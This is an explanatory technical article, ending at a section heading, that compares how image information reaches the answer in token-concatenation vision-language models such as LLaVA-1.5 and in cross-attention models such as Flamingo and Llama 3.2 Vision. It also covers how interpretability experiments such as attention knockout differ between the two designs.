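# How visual information flows in vision-language models that use cross-attention and in those that concatenate image tokens

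## How do the two designs feed an image to a language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. It can caption a photograph, transcribe a receipt or answer a question about a chart. Developers usually build one by taking a trained language model and a trained vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, and training a connection between them.

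Vision-language models feed an image to the language model in two main ways. In token concatenation, used by LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, the image features join the words in the language model's input sequence, and every layer processes both in the same way. In the cross-attention design, used by Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, the features stay outside the sequence, and extra layers inside the language model use them as keys and values to pass visual information to the words. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, which covers models of both kinds. Most of what researchers know about how visual information moves inside these systems comes from token concatenation, and how much of it applies to cross-attention models depends on mechanical details of the two designs.

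### The transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, gives the probability of a whole text as the product of such steps. For a text of three tokens, with the upright bar standing for "given", that is

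$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3)=P(w_1)\cdot P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdot P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2)$$

To generate an answer, the software picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. The name comes from the first transformers, which Google researchers built for translation in 2017. These had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation using the encoder's output. Today's language models keep the decoder but remove the encoder and the part of the decoder that used its output.

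The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the prompt's last token, called the final position, into probabilities for the first token of the answer.

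A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, using matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it multiplies the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

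$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a query vector. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values carry the information passed between positions. In the question "What colour is the dog?", a query at "dog" may match the key at "colour", which adds to the vector at "dog" the information that the question is about a colour. A layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. When the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, the operation is called self-attention.

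A causal mask restricts the sum to positions $j\le i$, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, "colour" cannot receive information from "dog", which comes after it.

The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network. It transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions.

These matrices together make up the model's weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that make the correct next token more probable. Developers can freeze some weights, which means leaving them unchanged while training the rest.

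### From pixels to vectors

The vision encoder is usually a transformer too. It cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and lets the patches exchange information through attention, without a causal mask. CLIP, a popular family of encoders, was trained to match photographs to their captions. The encoder's vectors rarely have the length or the meaning that the language model's layers require, so a small trained network, the projector, converts them.

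### An image in the sequence: LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5, which Haotian Liu and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the simplest examples of token concatenation. It connects a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model with 32 layers, through a two-layer projector. Its predecessor, LLaVA, used a one-layer projector. In *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion*, a survey of 125 multimodal models, An, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the change improved performance.

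Given a photograph of a brown dog and the question above, the software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The projector turns each patch vector into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Vicuna's residual stream. The text prompt contains a placeholder where the image belongs, and the software replaces it with the 576 projected vectors. This shifts the position of everything after the placeholder, which makes the model's internals harder to inspect. The method in *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), which measures attention to the image, has to record the expanded sequence length and use the placeholder's position to locate the image tokens.

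The sequence now consists of a short standing instruction, 576 image tokens, the question's few tokens, and a marker that opens the answer. Each of Vicuna's 32 layers computes queries, keys and values for the image tokens just as it does for the text tokens, and its feed-forward network also processes all 576 image tokens. Because the image precedes the question, the causal mask lets "colour" and "dog" attend to the image tokens but prevents the image tokens from attending to the question. The final position can attend to the whole sequence, and the model predicts "brown" from the vector at that position.

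The language model's architecture didn't have to change for this, but its weights did. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the language model, Vicuna, so that Vicuna could adapt to the new kind of input.

### An image beside the sequence: Flamingo

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used cross-attention in *Flamingo*. They started from Chinchilla language models with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion weights, froze all the weights in both the language models and the vision encoder, and trained only the parts connecting them.

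The first of these parts is the resampler. Its 64 learned query vectors attend to the encoder's features and produce 64 visual tokens, whether the input is a small image, a large one or a video clip. These tokens never enter the language model's sequence. In the brown dog example, Chinchilla's sequence contains only the text, with a tag marking where the image was.

The second part is a new block, inserted between the frozen layers of the language model. Write $y$ for the vectors at the text positions and $x$ for the 64 visual tokens. The block computes

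$$y' = y+\tanh(a)\cdot \text{CrossAttn}(y,x)$$

$$y'' = y'+\tanh(b)\cdot \text{FeedForward}(y')$$

and hands $y''$ to the next frozen layer. Cross-attention follows the same formula as self-attention, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. At "dog", the block forms a query, compares it with 64 image keys and adds a mixture of 64 image values to the residual stream at that position. Chinchilla's own self-attention then spreads the result to later words in the usual way.

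When a prompt contains several images, a mask also limits each text position to attending only to the image just before it. Information about earlier images can reach that position only through self-attention, from the text that followed those images. Alayrac and colleagues found this more effective than letting the text attend to all previous images directly. It also let a model trained on at most five images per sequence use 32.

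The scalars $a$ and $b$ are the gates. Each block has its own pair, and both start at zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the two equations initially reduce to $y''=y$, so each block passes the text vectors on unchanged and the enlarged network gives exactly the output of the original Chinchilla. Without the gates, each new block's random weights would add noise to every text position, and the frozen layers after it could not adjust.

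A closed gate can open even though nothing behind it affects the output yet, because the slope of $\tanh$ at zero is 1. The first training step can therefore move $a$ in whichever direction improves the prediction. The cross-attention weights get no signal in that step, because their signal is multiplied by $\tanh(a)$, which is still zero. They begin to learn once the gate has opened a little. The $\tanh$ function also keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1.

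Initializing the gates at zero protects the language model only at the beginning of training. Once the gates open, an image changes the text vectors. Freezing Chinchilla's weights preserves its abilities permanently.

Alayrac and colleagues tested these choices by ablation, retraining the smallest model, Flamingo-3B, with one component changed at a time. The overall score averages the model's results on five image and video benchmarks, each expressed as a percentage of the best result from a system fine-tuned for that benchmark.

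| Version of Flamingo-3B | Total weights | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Full gated block at every layer | 3.2 billion | 70.7 |
| Same block without the gates | 3.2 billion | 66.5 |
| Plain cross-attention layers | 2.4 billion | 66.9 |
| Grafting | 3.3 billion | 63.1 |
| Gated block at every fourth layer | 2.3 billion | 68.8 |
| One gated block in the middle | 2.0 billion | 59.8 |
| Language model trained along with the rest | 3.2 billion | 62.7 |

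Removing the gates lowered the score by 4.2 points and made training unstable. The plain version, which uses the cross-attention of the original translation transformer, scored 3.8 points lower, but it also had 0.8 billion fewer weights, so the form of the block may not account for the whole loss. Grafting is a fairer match in size. It leaves the language model unchanged and stacks new self-attention and cross-attention layers on top of its output, so the image enters only after the language model's final layer. That version scored 7.6 points lower. Training the language model instead of freezing it lowered the score by 8 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to forgetting, in which the model loses some of its earlier training while it learns the new task.

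These numbers are dated, since they come from a small 2022 model trained on a shortened schedule. All the variants in the table keep the image outside the sequence, so the results do not show whether cross-attention beats token concatenation. Using cross-attention at every fourth layer lowered the score by 1.9 points but made training 66% faster. DeepMind used that spacing in the 9-billion model and widened it to every seventh layer in the 80-billion model.

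### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announced two models that take images as input, with 11 billion and 90 billion weights. They are the most useful cross-attention models to compare with LLaVA and its relatives, because they are recent, capable and open to inspection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report Meta published two months earlier while the vision models were still in development, describes a design with a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer.

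The 11B model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 8 cross-attention layers among 40, at indices 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. A copy of the 90B configuration, also on Hugging Face, lists 20 among 100, with the same spacing up to index 98. The indices start at zero and include both kinds of layer, so there are three text layers before the first cross-attention layer, four between each cross-attention layer and the next, and one after the last. Without the added cross-attention layers, the smaller model has 32 text layers and the larger has 80.

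Layer numbers in experiments on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B count both text layers and cross-attention layers, so layer 13, a cross-attention layer, has only eleven text layers before it.

The block is Flamingo's with minor changes. In the source code of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the block normalises the text vectors, applies cross-attention, multiplies the result by the tanh of a gate and adds it to the residual stream. A feed-forward network with a second gate follows. The code initialises both gates to zero, then replaces those values with the trained ones. It also multiplies the cross-attention and feed-forward outputs by a mask that is zero at text positions with no image to attend to, so the block adds nothing there, whatever the gate values.

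Llama 3.2 Vision departs further from its ancestor in how it processes images. Meta's researchers observed that encoders trained to match pictures with captions lose fine detail about where things are. They therefore collect features from the encoder's 4th, 8th, 16th, 24th and 31st layers as well as from its final output, which comes after eight self-attention layers they added. This gives each patch six sets of 1,280 numbers, or 7,680 in total. A projector maps these to the width of the language model, which is 4,096 in the 11B model and 8,192 in the 90B. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, takes its features from a single encoder layer.

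There is no resampler for still images either. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the resulting count as 1,601 features for an image of 384 by 384 pixels and 6,404 for one at common video resolutions. The model fits an image into one to four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels. Each tile holds 40 by 40 patches, and the encoder adds one summary vector per tile. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a smaller figure, 2,308 tokens per image, because the first stage of training used tiles of 336 pixels, with 577 vectors in each of four tiles. At full resolution, text tokens can attend to a hundred times as many image vectors as in Flamingo.

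In the cross-attention design, image features do not lengthen the text sequence. Hugging Face's documentation for *Mllama* (the software name for this architecture) shows the text model processing a ten-word prompt preceded by an image marker, with an output of 13 positions. The same prompt would take up almost 600 positions in LLaVA-1.5. A separate mask determines which image tiles each text token may attend to.

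Meta froze the language model, as DeepMind had, but trained the vision encoder along with the new layers. Meta says the freeze keeps the text abilities of Llama 3.1 intact, so developers can replace the text-only model with the one that accepts images. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that the design saves computation, because full-resolution images do not have to pass through the feed-forward network of every layer. But the cross-attention layers alone would have added about 100 billion weights to the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion. Lee and colleagues also found that in the 11B model, the stored keys and values for the image take more memory than those for the text until the text grows long.

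### BLIP and the open models since

BLIP, an older and smaller cross-attention model, appears in some of the same experiments. Junnan Li and colleagues at Salesforce published it in 2022. They built its text half on BERT, a 2018 language model with about a hundred million weights, and put a cross-attention layer in every block. They trained the text and image halves together, without freezing the text half or using a gate that starts at zero. BLIP therefore uses cross-attention as Flamingo does, but its training changes the original language model's weights. Its successor, BLIP-2, feeds the image in through the language model's input instead.

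Most vision-language models place image tokens in the language model's input sequence. Of the 21 models that An and colleagues compared, 16 have no cross-attention inside the language model. The large open families of 2025, including Qwen-VL, InternVL, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4, use this design. Lee and colleagues excluded open cross-attention models from before Llama 3.2 Vision, such as OpenFlamingo and Otter, from their study because those models give the text far fewer visual tokens and perform worse. Experiments on modern cross-attention models have therefore usually used Llama 3.2 Vision.

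### "Cross-attention" in the literature

The term "cross-attention" does not always refer to cross-attention layers. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) describe extracting "cross-attention tensors" from every decoder layer of LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. All three are concatenation models, whose decoders have no cross-attention layers. Mann and colleagues record ordinary self-attention, restricted to attention from answer tokens to image tokens. The measurement is sensible, but its name could lead readers to mistake the results for evidence about Flamingo's design.

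The translation transformer of 2017 had cross-attention layers, but decoder-only language models don't, so Alayrac and colleagues had to insert them and train them from scratch. The survey by An and colleagues is therefore wrong to state that most modern language models already contain cross-attention layers into which developers can feed image features.

Researchers also label the timing of fusion inconsistently. Mann and colleagues classify LLaVA as "late fusion" and the other two models as "early fusion", while An and colleagues classify LLaVA as early fusion because its image features enter before the language model's first layer.

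A concatenation model can also use cross-attention before the image reaches the language model. BLIP-2 condenses the image with a module called the Q-Former, in which learned queries attend to the encoder's features much as in Flamingo's resampler, and then passes the output to the language model as input tokens. The label in a paper's abstract is therefore an unreliable guide to the design. It is safer to check where the language model's own layers get the keys and values for the image. If they compute them from positions in the same sequence as the text, the model uses token concatenation.

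## What paths can visual information take in each design?

Only attention moves information between positions, so we can find every possible path from the image to the answer by listing which positions can attend to which in each layer. This rules out some paths, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones a trained model relies on.

### Attention in blocks

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCA*, write self-attention over a mixed sequence as a grid of four blocks. Let $V$ hold the vectors at the image positions of a model such as LLaVA-1.5, and $T$ the vectors at its text positions. Leaving aside the split into heads, a self-attention layer adds the following to the residual streams:

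$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta V\\ \Delta T\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}A_{VV}&A_{VT}\\ A_{TV}&A_{TT}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}VW\\ TW\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $W$ is the layer's value matrix and each $A$ is a table of attention weights. The first letter of the subscript gives the positions that receive information, and the second gives the positions that supply it, so $A_{TV}$ carries information from image to text and $A_{VT}$ from text to image.

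The causal mask removes part of this grid. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes the mask as a matrix added to the attention scores, with minus infinity wherever position $i$ may not attend to position $j$, so those pairs get a weight of zero. If the image tokens come before the text, every entry of $A_{VT}$ is zero, while none of $A_{TV}$ is masked because every text token comes after every image token. About half of $A_{VV}$ is masked. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) points out that the first patch, in the top left corner of the image, cannot attend to any other patch, while the last patch can attend to all of them.

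A fixed instruction often precedes the image, and the image tokens can attend to it, but it doesn't change with the user's question.

Llama 3.2 Vision divides the work between two kinds of layer. With $X$ for the image features, $C_{TV}$ for the cross-attention weights and $W'$ for the cross-attention layer's own value matrix, the attention steps are

$$\text{text layer: }\ \Delta T=A_{TT}\,TW\qquad\qquad \text{cross-attention layer: }\ \Delta T=\tanh(a)\,C_{TV}\,XW'$$

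Neither kind of layer changes $X$. In the vLLM code, the cross-attention layer has no text-to-text attention, so text tokens cannot exchange information until the next text layer.

| Operation inside the language model | LLaVA-1.5 7B (32 layers) | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Image to image | all 32 layers | none |
| Image to text | all 32 layers | 8 cross-attention layers |
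| Text to text | all 32 layers | 32 text layers |
| Question to image, with the image first | none | none |
| Feed-forward network on image states | all 32 layers | none |

In both models the patches have already exchanged information in the vision encoder.

### From cross-attention to token concatenation in five steps

*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) lists five differences between the designs and explains how removing them turns cross-attention into token concatenation. It starts from a design in which each cross-attention layer runs beside a self-attention layer on the same input, and the model adds their outputs. Llama 3.2 Vision has a more complex design, which places the cross-attention layers between the text layers and gives them gates and feed-forward networks that would also have to be removed.

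The first difference is that a cross-attention layer has its own query, key, value and output matrices, whereas a concatenation model applies one set to both words and image patches. If the cross-attention layer reuses the matrices of the adjacent self-attention layer, this difference disappears, but the text still attends to the image and to other text in two separate operations.

Joint attention merges those two operations. A text position now compares its query with image keys and text keys together, and all the resulting weights sum to one. Write $s_{ij}$ for the scaled product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, $o_i^V$ for the output if position $i$ attended to the image alone, and $o_i^T$ for the output if it attended to the text alone. The formula for attention then gives

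$$\text{out}_i=\lambda_i\,o_i^V+(1-\lambda_i)\,o_i^T,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in V}e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j\in V}e^{s_{ij}}+\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

In joint attention, the image's share of the attention weight, $\lambda_i$, differs between positions, heads and prompts, and can be close to zero at a word like "the" in "What colour is the dog?" In Llama's cross-attention layers, the weights on the image sum to one even at words for which the image is irrelevant, and after training the gate $\tanh(a)$ is the same for every word and prompt. These layers can add less image information at a particular word only if the attention there falls on patches whose values contribute little. Joint attention also numbers words and patches in a single sequence of positions, while cross-attention layers traditionally don't encode where the image appeared relative to the words.

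The third difference is the number of layers. Once a layer attends to image and text jointly, the self-attention layer beside it is partly redundant, so the developer can remove it. The removal has to come after the merger, because replacing every self-attention layer with plain cross-attention would leave no text-to-text attention.

In the first three steps, every layer receives the same image features, and only the matrices that turn them into keys and values vary between layers. The fourth step updates the image states in each layer. They attend to the tokens before them, which fills in the block $A_{VV}$, and pass through the layer's feed-forward network.

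The last difference is that a text token in the cross-attention design attends only to the most recent image. The joint attention of the second step covers only the text since that image. Extending this joint attention to the whole sequence lets the token attend to older images and text too, which gives causal self-attention over one sequence, as in LLaVA.

Using a single GPU and a language model of 2 billion weights, Böhle and colleagues found that passing the image states through the feed-forward networks raised training memory by about three quarters, and full token concatenation nearly doubled it. Concatenation has its largest effect with video. After $k$ frames, each with $N$ image tokens and $T$ text tokens, a concatenation model stores keys and values for $k(T+N)$ positions per layer, while the cross-attention model needs them for $kT+N$. In a simulated video stream, the concatenation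 model processed 1.2 frames per second, compared with 6.8 for the cross-attention model, and used almost five times the memory.

For a prompt with one image, only the fourth step adds a new kind of path, which runs from patch to patch inside the language model. The first three steps affect how often text tokens attend to the image and how much information they receive from it.

The fifth step also matters when there are several images, because in the cross-attention design only tokens in the text sequence can carry information about an older image forward. These tokens need not be ordinary words. Böhle and colleagues use the marker that Qwen's prompt format places after each video frame. The marker attends to its frame in the cross-attention layers, and later words attend to the marker in the text layers. Böhle and colleagues call tokens that carry image information in this way gist tokens.

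In Llama 3.2 Vision, the image marker may be a carrier of the same kind. A diagram in PyTorch's documentation for *VisionCrossAttentionMask*, the code that builds the mask, shows that the marker can attend to the image. It also shows adjacent images being grouped. In its example, two images are followed by "These are two dogs" and a third by "This is a cat". The words of the first sentence can attend to both of the images before them, while those of the second can attend only to the third image.

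### The direct and text-mediated routes

Both designs allow the direct route and the text-mediated route. With the photograph of the brown dog, the final position in Llama 3.2 Vision forms its own query in each cross-attention layer, so it can get the colour directly from the patches that show the dog. Alternatively, the position of "dog" can get the colour first, and the final position can get it from there in a later text layer. LLaVA-1.5 uses self-attention for every step of both routes.

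The mask gives the final text position the same access to the image as any other text position, so visual information can reach the answer without first passing through the question, despite what the name "cross-attention" might suggest. If experiments on LLaVA show that the answer draws mostly on the question tokens, this is a result of training, since the architecture allows the direct route at every layer.

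The designs differ in what can happen before the text reads the image. In LLaVA, one patch can collect information from another inside the language model, and the final position can then read information about both from the first patch's state. In Llama 3.2 Vision, information from different patches can be combined only in the vision encoder or after the text has read the patches.

### Counting the paths

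LLaVA-1.5 13B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B are convenient to compare because both have 40 layers. In LLaVA, the final position can attend to the image tokens at any layer.

The text-mediated route needs two layers. All positions in a layer compute their keys and values from vectors that existed before that layer's attention, so whatever "dog" takes in at layer 10 becomes available to the final position at layer 11 at the earliest. The number of possible routes is therefore the number of ways to choose an earlier and a later layer from 40:

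$$\frac{40\times 39}{2}=780$$

In the Llama model, the question has to read the image at one of the 8 cross-attention layers, and the final position has to read the question at a later text layer. The cross-attention layers have the indices 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. After layer 3 there are 36 more layers, 7 of which are cross-attention layers, so 29 text layers remain. Each later cross-attention layer has four fewer text layers after it:

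$$29+25+21+17+13+9+5+1=120$$

The indices come from the configuration on Hugging Face. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._model_builders*, which Meta wrote, gives the same layer counts, with 32 text layers and one cross-attention layer for every four of them.

The same method works for other models. The last column below counts routes that carry information from one patch to another and then to the final position.

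| Model | Layers | Direct | Image to question to final position | Image to image to final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 32 | 496 | 496 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 40 | 40 | 780 | 780 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 40 | 8 | 120 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 100 | 20 | 780 | 0 |

These counts show how many opportunities each model has to move visual information, not how much it moves. One cross-attention layer could deliver everything the answer needs, and most of the 780 layer pairs in the 40-layer LLaVA may carry almost nothing. The counts also ignore longer chains, such as a route through two question tokens, and treat all the question's tokens as one group. By these counts, the smaller Llama has a fifth as many chances as the 40-layer LLaVA to read the image directly, and less than a sixth as many layer pairs for the text-mediated route. The ratio of text-mediated pairs to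 direct readings is similar in the smaller Llama (15) and the 32-layer LLaVA (15.5).

### When image states depend on the question

The question cannot change Llama's image features because they stay outside the text sequence. It also cannot change LLaVA's image states when the image comes first, because the causal mask stops them from attending to the question that follows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting image representations as static in *Seeing is Understanding*.

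The question still affects which visual information reaches the text tokens. "What colour is the dog?" and "How many trees are there?" produce different queries, which select different patches. In both designs, this selection happens when the text tokens attend to the image.

Placing the question before the image changes the situation:

| | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA: question affects image states | no | yes |
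| LLaVA: question tokens can read the image | yes | no |
| Llama 3.2 Vision: question affects image features | no | no |
| Llama 3.2 Vision: question tokens can read the image | yes | no |

In both designs, putting the question before the image prevents visual information from reaching the final position through the question tokens. The final position can still attend to the image and the question separately. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to put the question after the image marker, because the cross-attention mask determines which text can attend to the image. In a concatenation model, putting the question first also adds a route in which the image states take in information from the question and the final position then attends to those states. Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention, has no equivalent route.

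In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, a concatenation model. They compared the image states with those the model produced for the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and the whole difference came from the system prompt, which preceded the image. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. The question therefore changes the image states when it comes first, but on average less than the system prompt does.

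Even so, the model's accuracy fell when the question came before the image, from 35.1% to 27.0% on NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of related questions only if every answer is right. LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 12.3% to zero because it answered "Yes" to everything. Of the five models tested, only Gemma 3 showed no meaningful difference. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the loss to distance, since hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the final position, which then attends to it only weakly. Losing the text-mediated route could also contribute. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy, but this both shortens the distance and reopens the route, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

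Some concatenation models let information from the question reach the image tokens even when the image comes first. PaliGemma, a Google model, uses prefix attention, which *From Drop-off to Recovery* describes as attention in both directions across the whole input, including the image, the system prompt and the task text. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a narrower exception, called modality-mutual attention, which keeps the causal rule but also lets image tokens attend to the question. As a side effect, an earlier word in the question, such as "colour", can receive information about a later word, such as "dog", through the image tokens.

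Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention among the image tokens only, and *From Drop-off to Recovery* added it to a causal model in an experiment. This completes the block $A_{VV}$, so the top left patch can attend to the rest of the image, but image tokens still can't attend to a later question through $A_{VT}$.

Conversations with several images are a more common exception. If a user asks about one photograph and then sends another, the second photograph's image states in a concatenation model can depend on the first photograph and the conversation so far. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the language model leaves the features of both photographs unchanged.

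### What experiments should find

Some predictions follow from the architecture alone. If two runs of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B use the same prompt with different images, their text vectors must be identical until layer 3, the first cross-attention layer. New visual information can enter the text only at the eight cross-attention layers, so its effect should appear in steps. In LLaVA-1.5, it can enter from the first layer onwards. If LLaVA's text tokens receive most of their visual information at some middle depth, the same transfer in Llama can happen only at the cross-attention layers nearest that depth.

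When the image comes before the question, changing the question should not change the image states in either LLaVA or Llama. Activation patching that replaces only the image states with those from a run on the same image and a different question should therefore not affect the answer. It could affect the answer in PaliGemma, or in LLaVA when the question comes first.

The architecture does not predict which route dominates. Training may matter more, because Meta froze Llama's text layers, while LLaVA's developers trained theirs on images. In Llama, the attention heads that could carry "brown" from "dog" to the final position were trained only on text. If the text-mediated route dominates in Llama too, the cross-attention layers must add visual information in a form that those heads can already move.

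Layer skipping can test how much it matters that Llama lacks the image-to-image attention block. If LLaVA answers almost as well when its image states skip most layers, Llama loses little by leaving its image features unchanged. If LLaVA's accuracy drops sharply, either Llama's vision encoder must do the equivalent processing in advance, or Llama should fail on tasks that need it.

Prompts with several images should show the difference between the designs most clearly. Suppose a prompt contains one image, some text, a second image and a question about the first. In Llama, blocking later positions from attending to the first image's marker and the text between the images, at every layer, should remove all information about the first image from the answer. In LLaVA, later positions could still attend directly to the first image's tokens.

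## Does the same experiment measure the same thing in both designs?

Most tools for tracing information inside a model come from work on text-only language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) concludes that these tools carry over with moderate adjustments, particularly when researchers treat visual and textual inputs similarly. That is easy in LLaVA, where image tokens occupy positions in the sequence as text tokens do, but harder in Llama 3.2 Vision, where the image has no positions in the sequence. Experiments with the same name can therefore change different things in the two models.

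### Attention knockout

Knockout tests whether an answer depends on one group of positions attending to another. With the photograph of the brown dog, a researcher might stop the question tokens from attending to the image and check whether "brown" becomes less likely.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the method from earlier work on text-only models. They add a mask $M$ to the attention scores. With $s_{ij}$ for the scaled product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, the weights become

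$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}+M_{im})}$$

where $M_{ij}=-\infty$ if $i$ is in the group that should stop receiving information and $j$ is in the group that supplies it. As with the causal mask, the blocked positions then get a weight of zero.

The weights still have to sum to one, so in a concatenation model the remaining positions share the weight that the image had. If $\lambda_i$ is the image's share at position $i$, and $o_i^V$ and $o_i^T$ are the outputs from attending to the image alone and to the text alone, blocking the whole image changes the layer's output as follows:

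$$\lambda_i\,o_i^V+(1-\lambda_i)\,o_i^T\;\longrightarrow\;o_i^T$$

Knockout in LLaVA multiplies every text weight by $1/(1-\lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that went to the image. The text weights for "dog" grow by a quarter if that share is 20%, and fivefold if it is 80%. Knockout therefore removes visual information and also amplifies text, and either change could make "brown" less likely.

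In a cross-attention layer, all the keys come from the image, so blocking them all cannot shift weight to text keys. Instead, every term in the denominator becomes zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. The researcher then has to define the layer's output, and the natural choice is zero, so that the attention step adds nothing to the text vector.

Blocking only part of the image needs no such definition. Zhang and colleagues also block only the patches that show the objects in the question, or only the other patches. In Llama, blocking the dog's patches would move their attention weight to the rest of the image, so the total weight on the image would remain one. In LLaVA, some of that weight would move to the text.

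### How the code handles a text token with no image to attend to

Text that precedes the first image has no image keys to attend to even in ordinary use, so the published code has to handle this case. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.transformer*, blocking every key leaves the softmax without inputs and produces a NaN, the marker for an undefined number. The code temporarily unblocks the keys for the affected tokens so that the softmax gives valid weights. It then sets the outputs of both the attention and the block's feed-forward network to zero for those tokens. The mask in the vLLM code for Llama 3.2 Vision has the same effect, so in both programs the token's vector leaves the block unchanged.

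Following this rule in a knockout experiment also switches off the block's feed-forward network at the blocked position, whereas knockout in LLaVA leaves the layer's feed-forward network running. To stay closer to the LLaVA experiment, a researcher could set only the attention output to zero and let the feed-forward network work on the unchanged text vector:

$$y''=y+\tanh(b)\cdot\text{FeedForward}(y)$$

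Skipping the whole block has a different advantage. Doing so at all eight cross-attention layers turns the model back into the text-only Llama 3.1, because Meta froze the text layers.

Closing the gates would also remove the block's contribution, but at every text position at once, so it could not separate the direct route from the text-mediated route. Separating them requires blocking the final position and the question tokens separately.

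Blocking every image key can fail to remove visual information, depending on how the mask is implemented. The vLLM layer receives two separate masks, one for individual image keys and one for tokens with no image. If a researcher changes only the first, and replaces the scores of all image keys with the same very large negative number instead of $-\infty$, the token receives a plain average of all the image values, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Code for a Flamingo-style model on Hugging Face fills blocked scores in this way, but then sets the weights to zero for text that has no image.

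*FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) applies knockout to both designs, using LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen 2.5-VL 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The paper describes setting entries in the self-attention or cross-attention mask to $-\infty$, but does not specify whether Llama's gated feed-forward network still runs when all the image keys are blocked. That choice could change the size of the measured effect.

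### Measuring the change in the answer

Zhang and colleagues measure the probability of the model's original answer before knockout ($p_1$) and after it ($p_2$), and report the relative change, $100\,(p_2-p_1)/p_1$. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of −25%. The answers to their questions are one word or a short phrase, and their main results use only the answer's first token.

Captions and step-by-step solutions need a measure that covers many tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes accumulate. Saporita and colleagues correct for this by taking the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens:

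$$\Delta=100\cdot\frac{\hat p^{\,1/L}-p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}},\qquad p=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i,\qquad \hat p=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\hat p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th answer token in the normal run, and $\hat p_i$ is its probability after knockout. The root turns each product into a geometric mean, a kind of average probability per token.

Their example comes from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where the average answer with reasoning steps has 125 tokens. If knockout lowers the probability of every token by 5%, the probability of the whole answer changes by

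$$100\,(0.95^{125}-1)=-99.84\%$$

The normalised measure gives −5%. Without it, almost any intervention on a long answer would appear to destroy it.

The average can also hide a large effect on a single word. Suppose a caption has 20 tokens and knockout cuts the probability of "brown" by 90% without affecting the other tokens. The normalised change is then $100\,(0.1^{1/20}-1)$, or about −11%. Saporita and colleagues therefore also apply the formula to individual words, setting $L$ to the number of tokens in the word.

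This measure works the same way for both designs because it uses only the output probabilities, but it does not correct for differences in the intervention.

### The same window blocks different numbers of layers

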